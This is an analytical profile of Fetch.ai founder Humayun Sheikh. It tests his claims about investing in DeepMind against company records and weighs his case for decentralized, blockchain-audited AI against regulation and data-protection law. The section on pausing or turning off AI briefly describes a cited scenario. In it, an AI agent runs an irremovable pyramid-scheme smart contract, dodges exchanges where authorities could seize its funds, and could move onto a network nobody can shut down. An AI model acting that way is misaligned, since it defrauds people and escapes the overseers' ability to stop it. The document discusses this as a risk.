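# Humayun Sheikh's public statements on AI, AGI, decentralization and regulation

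## His DeepMind investment and the founding of Fetch.ai, to 2022

Humayun Sheikh is an entrepreneur from Pakistan who came to Britain as a student and stayed. He runs Fetch.ai, which he co-founded in 2017 to build AI agents and a blockchain for them to operate on. Since 2024 he has also chaired the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which set out to merge the crypto tokens of Fetch.ai and two other projects, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol. He calls himself the first investor in DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014. Interviewers tend to introduce him that way, and much of his standing as an AI commentator comes from it.

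Sheikh's public statements connect AI with decentralized technology, which most people encounter separately. The distant goal in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Artificial superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to answer, write and plan in ordinary language. An AI agent is software that is given a goal and carries out steps towards it, such as finding, booking and paying. Sheikh explained the difference on the podcast Thinking Crypto in spring 2024, using the example of a trip from London to Paris. A language model could write beautifully about Paris, but something else still had to check the next day's weather and order the cab.

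The other technology is the blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers and designed so that no single party can quietly change past entries. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain; Fetch.ai's is called FET. Sheikh told the same podcast that he had watched Bitcoin with some interest but got excited only when Ethereum arrived, because Ethereum can run programs and record the results as well as track payments. Decentralized AI combines the two technologies, spreading the data, computing, models or governance over many parties instead of one company holding them. In Sheikh's version, agents belonging to many owners deal with one another, and the blockchain records what they do.

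### His account of DeepMind

By his own account, Sheikh trained as a computer scientist, then went into the games industry, where he met Demis Hassabis, who had run a games studio before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. (Hassabis led the lab until August 2026, when he became its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).) The two discussed AGI and tried out ideas in games, which Sheikh considered a great place to test them. Sheikh says he then became DeepMind's first investor, looked after the commercialization of its AI, and left when Google bought the company.

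Accounts of Sheikh's investment in DeepMind have kept the same outline over the years but have described his role differently. Whitby introduced him as a "former lead investor" in *AI, machine learning, blockchain*, a September 2018 interview for a travel-industry events site. CoinDesk's *Humayun Sheikh*, a speaker biography for a 2024 crypto conference, describes him as "an early investor in several tech companies including DeepMind". The biography CoinDesk ran for its 2025 conference calls him a "founding investor". Sheikh made the fullest claim in late 2025, when he told VentureBeat, "I was one of the first five people at DeepMind and its first investor", and added that his cheque was the first one in.

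These phrases mean different things. An early investor may be one of dozens. A lead investor normally sets the terms of a funding round and puts in the largest share. The first investor is whoever invested before anyone else, even if the amount was very small. Whitby and the conference organisers may have chosen their own wording or taken it from Fetch.ai, so "lead" should not count against Sheikh personally. "First investor" and "first five people" are his own words.

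### What the records can and cannot confirm

The best dates come from the official register, Companies House, whose *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists share issues on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. A filing of 11 April 2011 records a new director, Luke Nosek, who represented Peter Thiel's Founders Fund on the board. This sequence suggests but does not prove that the February shares went to Thiel's fund. If they did, the December shares could have gone to an earlier investor. They could equally have gone to the founders as they divided the company among themselves, since DeepMind also split its existing shares on the day of the December issue. The list does not name the recipients. It records no appointment of Sheikh as a director up to March 2012, though a small early backer would not usually get a board seat.

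DeepMind filed an annual return made up to 23 September 2011 with a full list of shareholders, which could settle part of the matter. If Sheikh held shares in his own name by then, he should be on the list, but shares held through a company would appear under the company's name. The list would not show who invested first.

Press accounts suggest that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, rather than Sheikh, was DeepMind's lead investor. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* used a later annual return to work out shareholdings at the time of the Google deal. Founders Fund had 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, a little over 27%, and Hassabis had about 21%. These figures make it very hard to call Sheikh the lead investor overall, but he could have held a smaller stake, because the holdings Pulse names leave about 39% of the company unaccounted for. Pulse presumably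 included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton because he is famous, since his 13,126 shares were less than 0.1% of the company.

Hassabis, in remarks quoted by Pulse, called Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, and Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) also described Thiel's money as the first major investment. Both descriptions are consistent with a smaller investment before Thiel's. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who also backed DeepMind, gave an account that fits slightly less well with an earlier investment. Commenting on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he described the series A as the company's first round and said he had joined only for the two rounds after it. But people often leave out informal early money when they number rounds, and Tallinn was not yet an investor at the time.

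Sheikh's absence from the investor lists published at the time of the sale is weak evidence that he did not invest. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) named Tallinn, Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures but also left out Elon Musk, who held more than half a million shares.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, should be a better test because it covers the company's founding at length. According to the retelling in Millicosm's *Book Review*, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg went to America to find seed capital, met the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at a conference, and through him met Thiel, at which point DeepMind had an investor. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, another review, also says Hassabis raised capital from Thiel. Neither review mentions Sheikh. This counts somewhat against him, because founders looking for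 seed capital do not sound as if they already have a backer, though a small cheque would not have ended their search. A reviewer summarizing nearly 400 pages also has no particular reason to mention a minor shareholder.

The records are consistent with Sheikh's claim but don't support it. It is plausible that he invested in DeepMind, since he has said so publicly for years and one of his Fetch.ai co-founders, Toby Simpson, was formerly DeepMind's head of software design and would have known the people involved. His word is the only evidence for the amount he invested, his commercial role, and his claims to have been the first investor and one of DeepMind's first five people, three of whom would have been its founders.

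### His verdict on the lab and its sale

Sheikh told the trade site Unite.AI in about early 2021 that labs like DeepMind would probably have failed without Google. In late 2025, however, he told VentureBeat that the sale was "a good exit" but, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the team could have held out for a higher valuation.

A company may badly need a rich owner and still sell too cheaply, especially if more than one rich owner wants it. According to Millicosm, Thiel could not or would not supply the capital DeepMind needed, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it, and the eventual sale involved a bidding war. Outlets reported prices from $400 million to $600 million. DeepMind could therefore have bargained harder on price. Sheikh judged the sale as an investor, but Hassabis also wanted autonomy from Google and an oversight committee for the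 technology, and a team that holds out for more money may have less leverage on other terms.

Decent evidence supports the earlier claim that DeepMind needed Google. The lab lost £54.3 million in 2015 and spent £44.3 million on staff and related costs, according to the accounts Pulse cites. Some of that spending resulted from the purchase, since DeepMind grew from under 100 people to over 500 under Google. An independent DeepMind might have spent far less, but it would probably also have done less. The 2021 judgment looks too strong in tying survival to being bought, since OpenAI and Anthropic became leading labs without a sale of that kind. Sheikh put it better in 2024, when he said nobody could properly train a foundational language model without financing from the likes of Microsoft, Google or Nvidia.

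His other complaint was about products. He told Thinking Crypto that after leaving DeepMind, he thought over what had gone well and badly there and decided that commercialization needed work and that AI had to come in smaller pieces that people could use. Mallaby's book gives this some support. According to The Chip Letter, it describes at length how Google and DeepMind failed to capitalize on the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and fell behind OpenAI. Sheikh was speaking after all that had happened, so the remark does not show foresight.

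### Building on top of other people's models

The lesson Sheikh says he took from DeepMind is about money. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, which Google had and a small company did not. Language models were therefore "a big boys game". He expected three or four companies to train them and sell access alongside their other cloud services, until one model was much like another. A "smallish entity" that wanted to make a difference should not compete there. It should "sit above" the models and build the agents that turn a model's understanding of a request into a completed task. (He later made the cost of training into an argument about corporate power as well.)

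This is sensible business advice for a start-up, whether or not he was DeepMind's first investor. But his count of companies was too low. Millicosm's 2026 review lists eight companies besides Google with competitive models, several of them Chinese.

His statements closer to the time also differ a bit from his 2024 account. In 2018 he told Whitby that only companies with "massive data stores" and large sums to spend on people and tools could run effective AI, and he spent much of that interview on giving people control of their data. He barely mentioned computing power, which is central to the 2024 account. Perhaps he chose the angle that suited a travel audience. But he described the lesson he learned at the 2014 exit ten years afterwards, when ChatGPT had already made the cost of training widely known, and his account may have become tidier over time.

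The same caution applies to dates. Sheikh told VentureBeat that "even in 2013" it was clear to him that agentic systems would be the ones that worked. The 2018 interview shows that he was betting on agents well before they became fashionable, but the five years before it are harder to document. VentureBeat reports that the company was founded in 2017 but began work in 2015, and that Sheikh funded the early period with his DeepMind proceeds. He had other businesses in those years. BeInCrypto's *Humayun Sheikh*, an author biography, mentions uVue, itzMe and the commodities firm Mettalis Group. IQ.wiki's *Humayun Sheikh*, a crypto wiki page and a weak source, says he chaired Mettalis from 2013 to 2017 and ran itzMe, a machine-learning company, from August 2014 to December 2017. The 2015 work may have begun under the itzMe name.

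### What Fetch.ai first meant by an agent

Sheikh founded Fetch.ai with Simpson and Thomas Hain, a machine-learning professor in Sheffield. The company launched publicly in March 2018 and had 25 people in Cambridge by that autumn. It planned to build "autonomous economic agents", programs that trade and organize data for their owners. With wi-Q Technologies, which made mobile ordering software for hotels, it planned an agent that might offer a late checkout to a guest who had run up a large bar bill the day before. Sheikh also imagined the hotel room as an agent that would report its own broken television. The traveller's agent would find and book the best room without the traveller going online.

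He proposed using an agent to connect a large company's existing system to the new network, and did not expect such companies to rebuild their systems around a blockchain. This was a more modest proposal than many blockchain companies were making in 2018. He said booking platforms such as Airbnb cost the consumer around 10%, against 0.1% on a decentralized system. That comparison is hard to accept as it stands, because a platform's fee also pays for handling disputes and finding customers, which somebody would still have to do. He recognized that strangers need a reason to trust each other, and proposed tamper-proof ratings, though a blockchain can only protect a rating from later changes, not ensure that the guest who left it was honest.

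The parking trial in Munich, from about 2021, applied the same idea to a city. Software agents were to negotiate over parking spaces and prices on behalf of drivers and car-park owners. Such an agent needs to know which spaces are available, what its owner will pay and how to bargain, but it doesn't need anything close to general intelligence. That fits with Sheikh's view at about the same time that AGI was still "quite far away". Fetch.ai's plans did not depend on it. The phrase is too vague to score as a forecast, but it helps show how his emphasis changed once he was chairing the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance.

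Progress was slower than he had hoped. In 2018 Whitby reported that the first agents should be fully deployable by the end of 2019. Crowdfund Insider's interview *Humayun Sheikh* dates from shortly after Britain's ban on selling crypto derivatives to the public took effect in early 2021. In it he called agents both "our bread and butter" and "futuristic", and said they needed deployment. Much of the interview was about Mettalex, his exchange for trading commodities on a blockchain.

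### Who interviewed him, and how far to trust the words

Most of Sheikh's interviewers come from the crypto and trade press, and few had much reason to challenge him. The host of Thinking Crypto told him he was a big fan of Fetch.ai, and moved straight from the DeepMind story to asking how Sheikh had discovered crypto. VentureBeat's article on a product launch mixes an interview with a press release. CoinDesk interviewed him on video, in one case for five rapid-fire questions. FXStreet's *Fetch.ai CEO Humayun Sheikh challenges crypto hype* (2025) is a press release promoting a podcast by the company Quranium, hosted by its chief executive.

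The written interviews have been edited, so a sentence outside quotation marks may be the journalist's. The Thinking Crypto podcast has an automatic transcript, which renders Sheikh as "Shake", OpenAI as "Opening Eye" and the ASI token as the "Aside token". It is good enough for following an argument over several minutes but is poor evidence for any single word. At one point he appears to say that when he was at DeepMind, it was already using transformer technology to train agents that learned games by reading the instructions. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, three years after he left. From the transcript alone, it is unclear whether the software mistranscribed him or he was speaking loosely about older language techniques.

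## The case against corporate control of AI, 2023 to 2024

By early 2024 Sheikh was basing an argument against corporate power on what he had learned about the cost of training models. When CoinDesk asked him in a quick question round for AI's biggest risk, he answered "non inclusion and corporate control". He gave his reasons in a longer interview with CoinDesk (2024), which aired on 24 January, and on Thinking Crypto that spring. Some of his reasons concern who earns money from AI, and others concern safety. The two kinds need to be judged separately, because a system could pay its contributors fairly and still be dangerous.

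### From costly computing to unpaid contributors

Few companies can afford that cost, so the infrastructure, Sheikh told CoinDesk, is "mostly in four or five big companies". His example was OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that promised to share its work. He said Microsoft and other large corporations were paying for it and concluded that "it will never be open". He also said that developers kept poor records of where their training data came from and who held the copyright, and that people who built a model on their own had no obvious way to earn from it except by handing it to a large company. He only partly stated his conclusion that the value ends up with the corporations, while the people who supply data and build models get little of it.

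Sheikh's starting point, that a few large organizations hold the data and the computing power, is sound. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, begins from the same observation. It cites lawsuits that accuse AI companies of extracting value from data producers without consent.

Sheikh's inference from Microsoft's money to OpenAI's secrecy is weaker. In the Thinking Crypto interview, he named *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as his favourite book. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* lists several commercial reasons for a company to give its research away. The company may own something that becomes more valuable when other people use the free product, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. By that logic, Microsoft, which rents out cloud computing, could profit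 from a free model that people ran on its machines. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so "never" was too strong. But Sheikh was right about the models that matter most, because OpenAI kept its strongest ones closed.

Sheikh had partly anticipated this objection. He told CoinDesk that open source was on the rise, "but that's a model", probably meaning that a free model still has to run on somebody's computers. Bostrom's paper supports him. If everybody has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data decide who leads, and influence over AI follows existing wealth more closely. But this is also a problem for Sheikh's remedy, because better records don't give anyone more computing power.

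Concentration alone also doesn't explain why contributors go unpaid. A rich company can buy a licence, and Singh and colleagues say that large AI companies already buy some data through a broker-like system. Contributors lose out if they have no enforceable claim or too little bargaining power, or if nobody can trace what they contributed. Sheikh's proposal mainly addresses the tracing problem.

### A ledger that pays contributors

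In Sheikh's scheme, a blockchain would record whose data went into a model, who trained it and what it earned, and the contributors would share the proceeds. The host's notes for *Fetch AI*, an Epicenter podcast episode with Sheikh, describe a supply chain to which some people bring tokens and others data sets. *SoK* (2024), a survey sympathetic to the idea, adds that a public history of each AI agent's actions could help reward cooperation and penalize cheating.

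The hard part is working out what a contribution is worth. Singh and colleagues favour decentralization, but they describe a standoff between a patient and a medical company. The patient won't show the data before payment, because data is easy to copy, and the company won't pay before seeing whether the data is useful. A method called Data Shapley values each contributor's data by measuring how much a model improves when that data is added to different combinations of the others' data. With only 20 contributors there are more than a million combinations, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each. Approximations greatly reduce the computation, but Singh and colleagues still consider the existing methods too demanding for very large data sets. They also warn about free riders and expect most people to lack the time to negotiate over their own data.

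A blockchain would preserve whatever people enter, right or wrong, as with the hotel ratings Sheikh proposed in 2018. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a group of universities and blockchain companies, also points out this limit. If someone registers a stranger's photographs, the payments will go to the wrong person. A company that takes data without permission has little reason to register it. Making it do so would take copyright law or a contract, and an ordinary database could then handle many of the payments. Sheikh granted on Thinking Crypto that a centralized system could also provide this sort of visibility, "but then who controls it is the question".

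Sheikh also told CoinDesk that the top technology companies were all "aggregators", which gather information, products or services in one place, and that AI agents would make them unnecessary by finding one another directly. But the agents would need some kind of directory, and whoever ran it and ranked the results could become an aggregator too. Fetch.ai wanted to supply the framework for discovering agents.

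CoinDesk asked Sheikh where AI and crypto would be in five years. He said that recording data and sharing out the value through blockchains was already starting to happen and would take less than five years, which means before January 2029. Nearly three years later, progress is slow. Allen and colleagues report that decentralized governance and infrastructure "have yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviewed the leading projects, including Fetch.ai's, and found that most of the computing happened off the blockchain and that many of the services looked like centralized ones with a token added.

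### The mistake that nobody outside can see

Sheikh's safety argument doesn't require the companies to be greedy. On Thinking Crypto he said that a large company could get AI wrong without wanting to, as Google had with its "video and picture software". He almost certainly meant the image generator in Google's Gemini, which the company stopped from drawing people in February 2024 after it had produced historically inaccurate pictures. He then asked the host to imagine the same kind of mistake in an AGI that controlled, taught and assessed itself, and that "builds the wrong model in itself". Under centralized control, he said, "nobody can see it". On a blockchain, people could see whose data went into training and which agent took which action. (He recommended the same records to regulators.)

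The Google example weakens Sheikh's case. Users outside Google noticed the error within weeks, and Google could switch the feature off because it controlled it. Sheikh could reply that a strange image is easy to spot, whereas an AGI's mistaken understanding of the world might go unnoticed until it had done serious damage. This is a reasonable worry, and Bostrom gives a reason to think outsiders would help. He suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. He therefore favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. A company can allow that without giving up control of its model.

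It is much less clear that a ledger would expose the mistake Sheikh describes. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and a complete list of its training data and actions would not reveal what those numbers mean. Allen and colleagues note that this kind of transparency doesn't explain why a system produced a particular output. They add that existing projects appear to keep much of their training data and many saved versions of their models off the blockchain, where users often can't access them.

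Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), who have argued most directly for Sheikh's position, concede part of this. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, written for Algovera, a company that works on decentralized AI, they accept that decentralized models can be as opaque as any others. They make a more modest case for a permanent public record, which could hold reports of accidents and mistakes for developers to learn from, as the aviation industry does. Such a record would be useful, but it could include only accidents that someone had noticed.

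### Who can pause it or turn it off

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it could take away the power to correct errors, even visible ones. Suppose a team has a working superintelligence and needs six more months to make it safe. If it has a long lead, it can wait. If many rivals have the same code, a less careful one will probably overtake it, and the more rivals there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having many AIs keep one another in check may not help much either, because developers who share code can also share its flaws.

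Openness and decentralization are different, since one company could publish everything it does and a network with many owners could keep its code private. Bostrom's objection applies to Sheikh's programme only to the extent that the programme would give more groups near-leading AI, which seems to be its long-run aim. Bostrom also grants that closer competition makes it less likely that a small group captures the gains from advanced AI, which is the benefit Sheikh cares about most. The choice between their positions depends mainly on whether one fears a careful monopolist or a careless competitor more, and Sheikh's interviews from this period hardly mention careless competitors.

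Blockchains can also make harm by AI agents harder to stop. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the example of an AI agent that sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Nobody can remove the contract afterwards, and the agent may learn to avoid the exchanges where authorities could intercept its money. Fetch.ai builds agents that can pay for things, so the example is relevant to its work. But Allen and colleagues point out that a crypto wallet doesn't make an agent unstoppable, since administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. The danger would grow if the agent itself moved onto a network that no single party could switch off, because it would then lack the central controller whose absence Sheikh treats as a safety feature.

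Clifton and colleagues also argue that if a decentralized group discovered a technique that might lead to AGI, it would have to explain the technique to its voters before they could decide whether to go ahead, and any of them could leak it.

### Who gets the votes

Blockchain projects usually give token holders votes in proportion to the number of tokens they hold. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Fetch.ai among the projects that base their decisions on a token.

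The best argument for such voting is a 2018 case at Google. Clifton and colleagues recall that about 4,000 employees petitioned the company against work on autonomous warfare and persuaded it to give up a military contract. The employees had no vote, so management could reverse the decision at any time. In a token-governed organization, a majority vote could have made the policy binding.

How widely tokens spread control depends on who holds them. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) examined four projects and found that the initial tokens typically went to founders, staff, investors and advisers in return for their work or capital. *Decentralization illusion in Decentralized Finance* (2022) studied votes at MakerDAO, a lending project where any token holder can vote on a website, and found that control was still highly centralized. Neither paper measured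 holdings of Fetch.ai's token, FET, so they show a common pattern but not whether it applies to Fetch.ai.

The pattern matters for Sheikh's complaint about "non inclusion". Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 participants in token-governed organizations, 79% of whom were men between 20 and 40. A token vote resembles a shareholders' meeting more than an election, so someone whose writing helped train a model would have no say in it without also acquiring tokens. A contributor paid in tokens would have some say. This is probably the most attractive version of Sheikh's idea, but the valuation problem would have to be solved first.

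### His concessions and his stake in the outcome

Sheikh was fairly candid about the weaknesses of decentralized AI. He told Thinking Crypto that decentralization had an "inherent problem" in being "a lot tougher to do", and mentioned governance and decision-making in particular. He thought centralized and decentralized AI might well coexist, with some people preferring one or the other. He also said that nobody would adopt decentralized AI until it was at least as efficient as centralized AI. Whether it can meet that standard is still unsettled, since Allen and colleagues say that decentralized projects have mostly shown that large-scale training is feasible and have yet to compare costs rigorously.

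Sheikh proposed to address the inefficiency by bringing several projects together under one token and "one governance". This makes sense for developers, who would not have to deal with ten different tokens. It is also a step back towards central control, and it suggests that he saw decentralization as something he could trade for convenience. His alliance partner Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, wrote more bluntly in *Dr Ben Goertzel*, an article for City AM, that decentralization is "not intrinsically a good thing" and can work better or worse than centralization. Goertzel still wanted decentralized networks to have more control over AI than the largest corporations.

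Sheikh also criticized crypto. He told CoinDesk that the industry looked for a new theme in every upswing and that AI seemed to be the current one, though he thought there were also genuine reasons for the interest. A couple of months earlier, Fortune's *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* (2023) had been harsher, saying that to people with only a crypto thesis "everything looks like it needs a decentralized database slapped on it". Sheikh admitted to Thinking Crypto that crypto had often had a "wonderful solution" and no problem to apply it to, and he hoped AI would be that problem.

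He had a financial reason to hope so, since he ran the company behind FET and people who accepted his argument had a reason to want the token. When he spoke to Thinking Crypto, holders were voting on the merger he was there to explain. He declined to predict the price but hoped that the merged token would rank among the top 20 or 25 and that the combined project would be worth more than the sum of its parts. He did say "of course I'm biased to my own space, which is AI", but he was admitting enthusiasm without disclosing what he owned. Neither interviewer asked how much FET he held. His financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to his concessions, which ran against that interest, than to his claim, made on the same podcast without figures, that decentralized agents were getting more traction than centralized ones.

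### A game for three or four companies

Sheikh predicted that only three or four companies would train large language models and that the models would become commodities. He told Thinking Crypto that both were already happening, and pointed to the upheavals at OpenAI and at Inflection, a start-up whose leaders had just left for Microsoft.

In late 2026, he looks right about the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But many more companies are still competing than he expected, including the eight competitors to Google counted earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as proliferating and "reshaping the global AI landscape", and the best of them, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the leaders. Sheikh did say that better techniques would reduce the computing and data a model needed, but he doesn't seem to have considered that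 this would let more companies compete.

Part of the forecast was that AI models would become commodities, and this has happened to all but the best models. A customer who can accept a model some months behind the best has several to choose from and can download one for free. The leading companies still compete on quality and hold back some of their strongest models, which sellers of interchangeable goods would have little reason to do.

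This forecast is in some tension with his warning about corporate control. If models are much alike, owning one gives a company little power over anyone. The power would lie with whoever owns the chips and data centres, or with the intermediary between the models and the customer. Sheikh's ledger does not change who owns the chips and data centres, and he wanted Fetch.ai to be the intermediary.

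## Regulation and public audit of AI, 2023 to 2025

In spring 2024 Sheikh seemed to welcome regulation. He told Thinking Crypto that AI "will also have regulation" and that a decentralized, auditable system "gives us an edge" because "the regulator can come and monitor all the time". By June 2025 he sounded more worried about having too many rules. He told Benzinga that existing e-commerce rules were enough for agents that book and pay, that over-regulation was unnecessary, and that agents should be kept away from power and medical systems.

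These remarks are about regulation in general. Sheikh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act, on the AI bill that Britain's government promised in 2024, or on the AI safety summits, the first of which Britain hosted in November 2023. He may have mentioned one of these topics in his many podcast interviews.

Sheikh's company, Fetch.ai, did discuss the EU Act. Its unsigned article *Can There Be Cooperation on AI Regulations?* (August 2023) argued that international cooperation was probably the only route to a global agreement on AI, and described a proposal for a UN body modelled on the international climate panel. The article can't be treated as a statement of Sheikh's own views, and it doesn't mention blockchains or audits, which were the core of what he said the following spring. It also prematurely called the EU Act "recently-approved", when the European Parliament had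 approved only its negotiating position.

### Whether his two positions fit together

Sheikh's 2024 and 2025 statements on regulation are, strictly speaking, consistent. In 2024 he was predicting regulation and explaining why his side would cope with it, not asking for it. He was also talking partly about training a superintelligence, whereas in 2025 he was talking about software that buys things. Someone can reasonably want close scrutiny of superintelligence training and light rules for purchasing software.

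But if e-commerce rules are enough for AI agents, there is much less commercial reason to offer continuous monitoring. It is an advantage only if regulators require it or customers will pay for it, and e-commerce rules don't require it. An online travel agency keeps its bookings in an ordinary database and shows them to a regulator who asks. A centralized competitor could comply with the same rules just as easily and probably more cheaply. Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that putting this kind of audit on a blockchain was still "too cumbersome".

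E-commerce rules may not be enough, because they mostly assume that a person reads the offer and presses the button. Online shoppers in Britain and the EU usually have 14 days to cancel a purchase, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates or most passenger transport. A traveller whose AI agent books the wrong night therefore has no automatic right to cancel and would have to argue with the hotel or the agent's supplier. A decent contract or a small amendment to the rules could fix that, so Sheikh is probably right that booking agents don't need a large new law.

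His exclusion of power and medical systems is harder to put into practice. It isn't obvious who would enforce it on an open network where anyone can publish an agent. It is also unclear which agents it would cover. On Thinking Crypto he imagined telling a washing machine when to run and asking it to save ten dollars' worth of energy. If millions of such agents respond to the same price at the same minute, they could strain the grid even though none of them has access to its controls.

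### What a record of a trip to Paris could show

Sheikh's example of a trip from London to Paris is a good test of the audit argument. Suppose a traveller asks for a train tomorrow and a quiet hotel near the station, and the agent books a noisy one across the city. Suppose also that every agent involved writes its actions to a blockchain, as Sheikh proposed. An investigator could then put these questions to the record:

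| Question | What the on-chain record could show |
|---|---|
| Which agent made the booking? | The agent's address on the network, but not its owner, unless someone keeps a register linking the two |
| When did it act? | The approximate time of each recorded step |
| What did it pay, and to whom? | The amount and the receiving address |
| Why did the model choose this hotel? | Nothing, beyond the fact that the agent booked it |
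| What data went into the model? | Nothing, if another company trained it privately |
| Was the hotel really quiet? | At most, that somebody described it that way, and when |

The first three answers are useful because neither the hotel nor the agent's owner could secretly change them later, which would settle a fair number of ordinary disputes about who paid what and when.

The gap on training data is especially awkward for Sheikh, because he had listed visible training data as a benefit of a blockchain. A blockchain might provide that for a model his alliance trained itself, but Fetch.ai's agents were meant to rely on language models from other companies, which keep most details of their training data private. The model that interprets the traveller's request could therefore be the least visible part of the system.

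An investigator could partly explain why the model chose the hotel, but only with a much fuller log. The log would need to include the exact request, the model version and the hotels it considered. The investigator could then rerun the request, changing one detail at a time, to see what alters the choice. Such a log would be far more informative than a list of payments, but it would also be bulky and full of personal details, so an ordinary private database would suit it better than a public ledger. The same limit applies to the hidden mistake that Sheikh feared in an AGI, where the stakes are higher.

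Recording an action also doesn't prevent it. Sheikh told CoinDesk in January 2024 that a model's inventions were acceptable in a picture or a film, but that an agent's actions had to be exact. A $100 payment can't turn out to be $1,000 or $1 million. He is right about this, but a blockchain would accurately record a payment of the wrong amount. To prevent that payment, the agent needs a spending limit, or a person who has to approve the payment before the money moves.

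In May 2022 a company called Wonop sued Fetch.ai's UK company for failing to pay it FET tokens, according to the High Court judgment in *Wonop ApS v Simon Jagger & Ors* (Briggs, 2026). A blockchain alone could not have settled the dispute, because it can show whether tokens moved between addresses, but whether the company owed them depended on a contract. In November 2023 a court order made Wonop a creditor for $746,165.98 plus interest and costs.

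### Logs and erasure under European law

The EU AI Act requires a record similar to Sheikh's for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but does not require a blockchain. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use them must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must give the authorities access on a reasoned request.

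The Act also requires suppliers to report and then investigate serious incidents, such as a death or an irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI and…regulation* (2025). Sheikh skipped over the practical problem of how a regulator that can constantly watch millions of bookings would know which ones to examine, and incident reports give it a place to start.

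The Paris agent would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, safety components in the electricity supply, and many medical devices. The Act is fairly close to Sheikh's position in 2025, with lighter rules for shopping and more caution about power and medicine. But he wanted agents kept away from power and medical systems, whereas the Act allows AI in them under conditions. Leaving booking agents outside the high-risk rules also means that the law doesn't require them to keep the logs that he thought would give his side an edge.

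A public blockchain would add one benefit to the EU's approach by making it much harder for a company to alter its own logs after an accident. The company could keep its logs private and still get most of this benefit by publishing only a fingerprint of each day's log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. This is a sensible use of a blockchain, though a much smaller one than running the agents' whole economy on it.

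The logging duty is also being postponed. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the European Commission published a package of amendments to its digital laws on 19 November 2025. It proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Skadden (2026) reported in May that the package was heading towards completion before the original deadline. Under the proposed timetable, the first high-risk systems may have another year before they must keep these logs.

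Data protection law poses a more basic problem for a permanent public record. The Paris booking reveals where somebody will sleep and when their home may be empty. Replacing the traveller's name with a network address protects them only until someone connects the two. A blockchain's main selling point is that nobody can erase its records, which conflicts with the right EU law gives people, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased.

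In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law. It suggested storing the data elsewhere and putting a digital fingerprint of it, such as a hash, on the chain, but warned that even the fingerprint can count as personal data.

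This advice conflicts with the idea of a regulator who can see everything at any time. If Fetch.ai followed it, the regulator would see only fingerprints and would have to ask whoever held a booking for its contents. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the booking since the fingerprint was made. Otherwise, this would be close to an ordinary audit, dependent on the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

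### Britain, the banks and the move to Dubai

Sheikh's specific complaints about regulation are nearly all about crypto. When Crowdfund Insider asked him about Britain's ban on selling crypto derivatives to the public, he said it had been coming because trading them had hurt a lot of people, which he blamed on a lack of education. But he objected that a blanket ban also prohibited useful products, while the public could still trade comparable contracts on commodities. This objection is reasonable, but he was about to launch Mettalex, his own commodities exchange.

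On Thinking Crypto in 2024, Sheikh said that Fetch.ai suffered a "double whammy" in Britain because it worked both in AI, which was "now getting to be regulated", and in crypto. His examples were the lack of clarity about crypto and the high-street banks, which he said "don't want to touch crypto" even when a company is legitimate and has all its approvals. He didn't name an AI rule that had caused the company trouble. Fetch.ai had therefore moved its crypto operations to Dubai, which was more welcoming and had regulation in place. It had earlier put its foundation in Singapore, where the rules on issuing tokens were clearer. He was choosing places with clear crypto rules, which fits better with his 2024 remarks on AI than with a general dislike of regulation.

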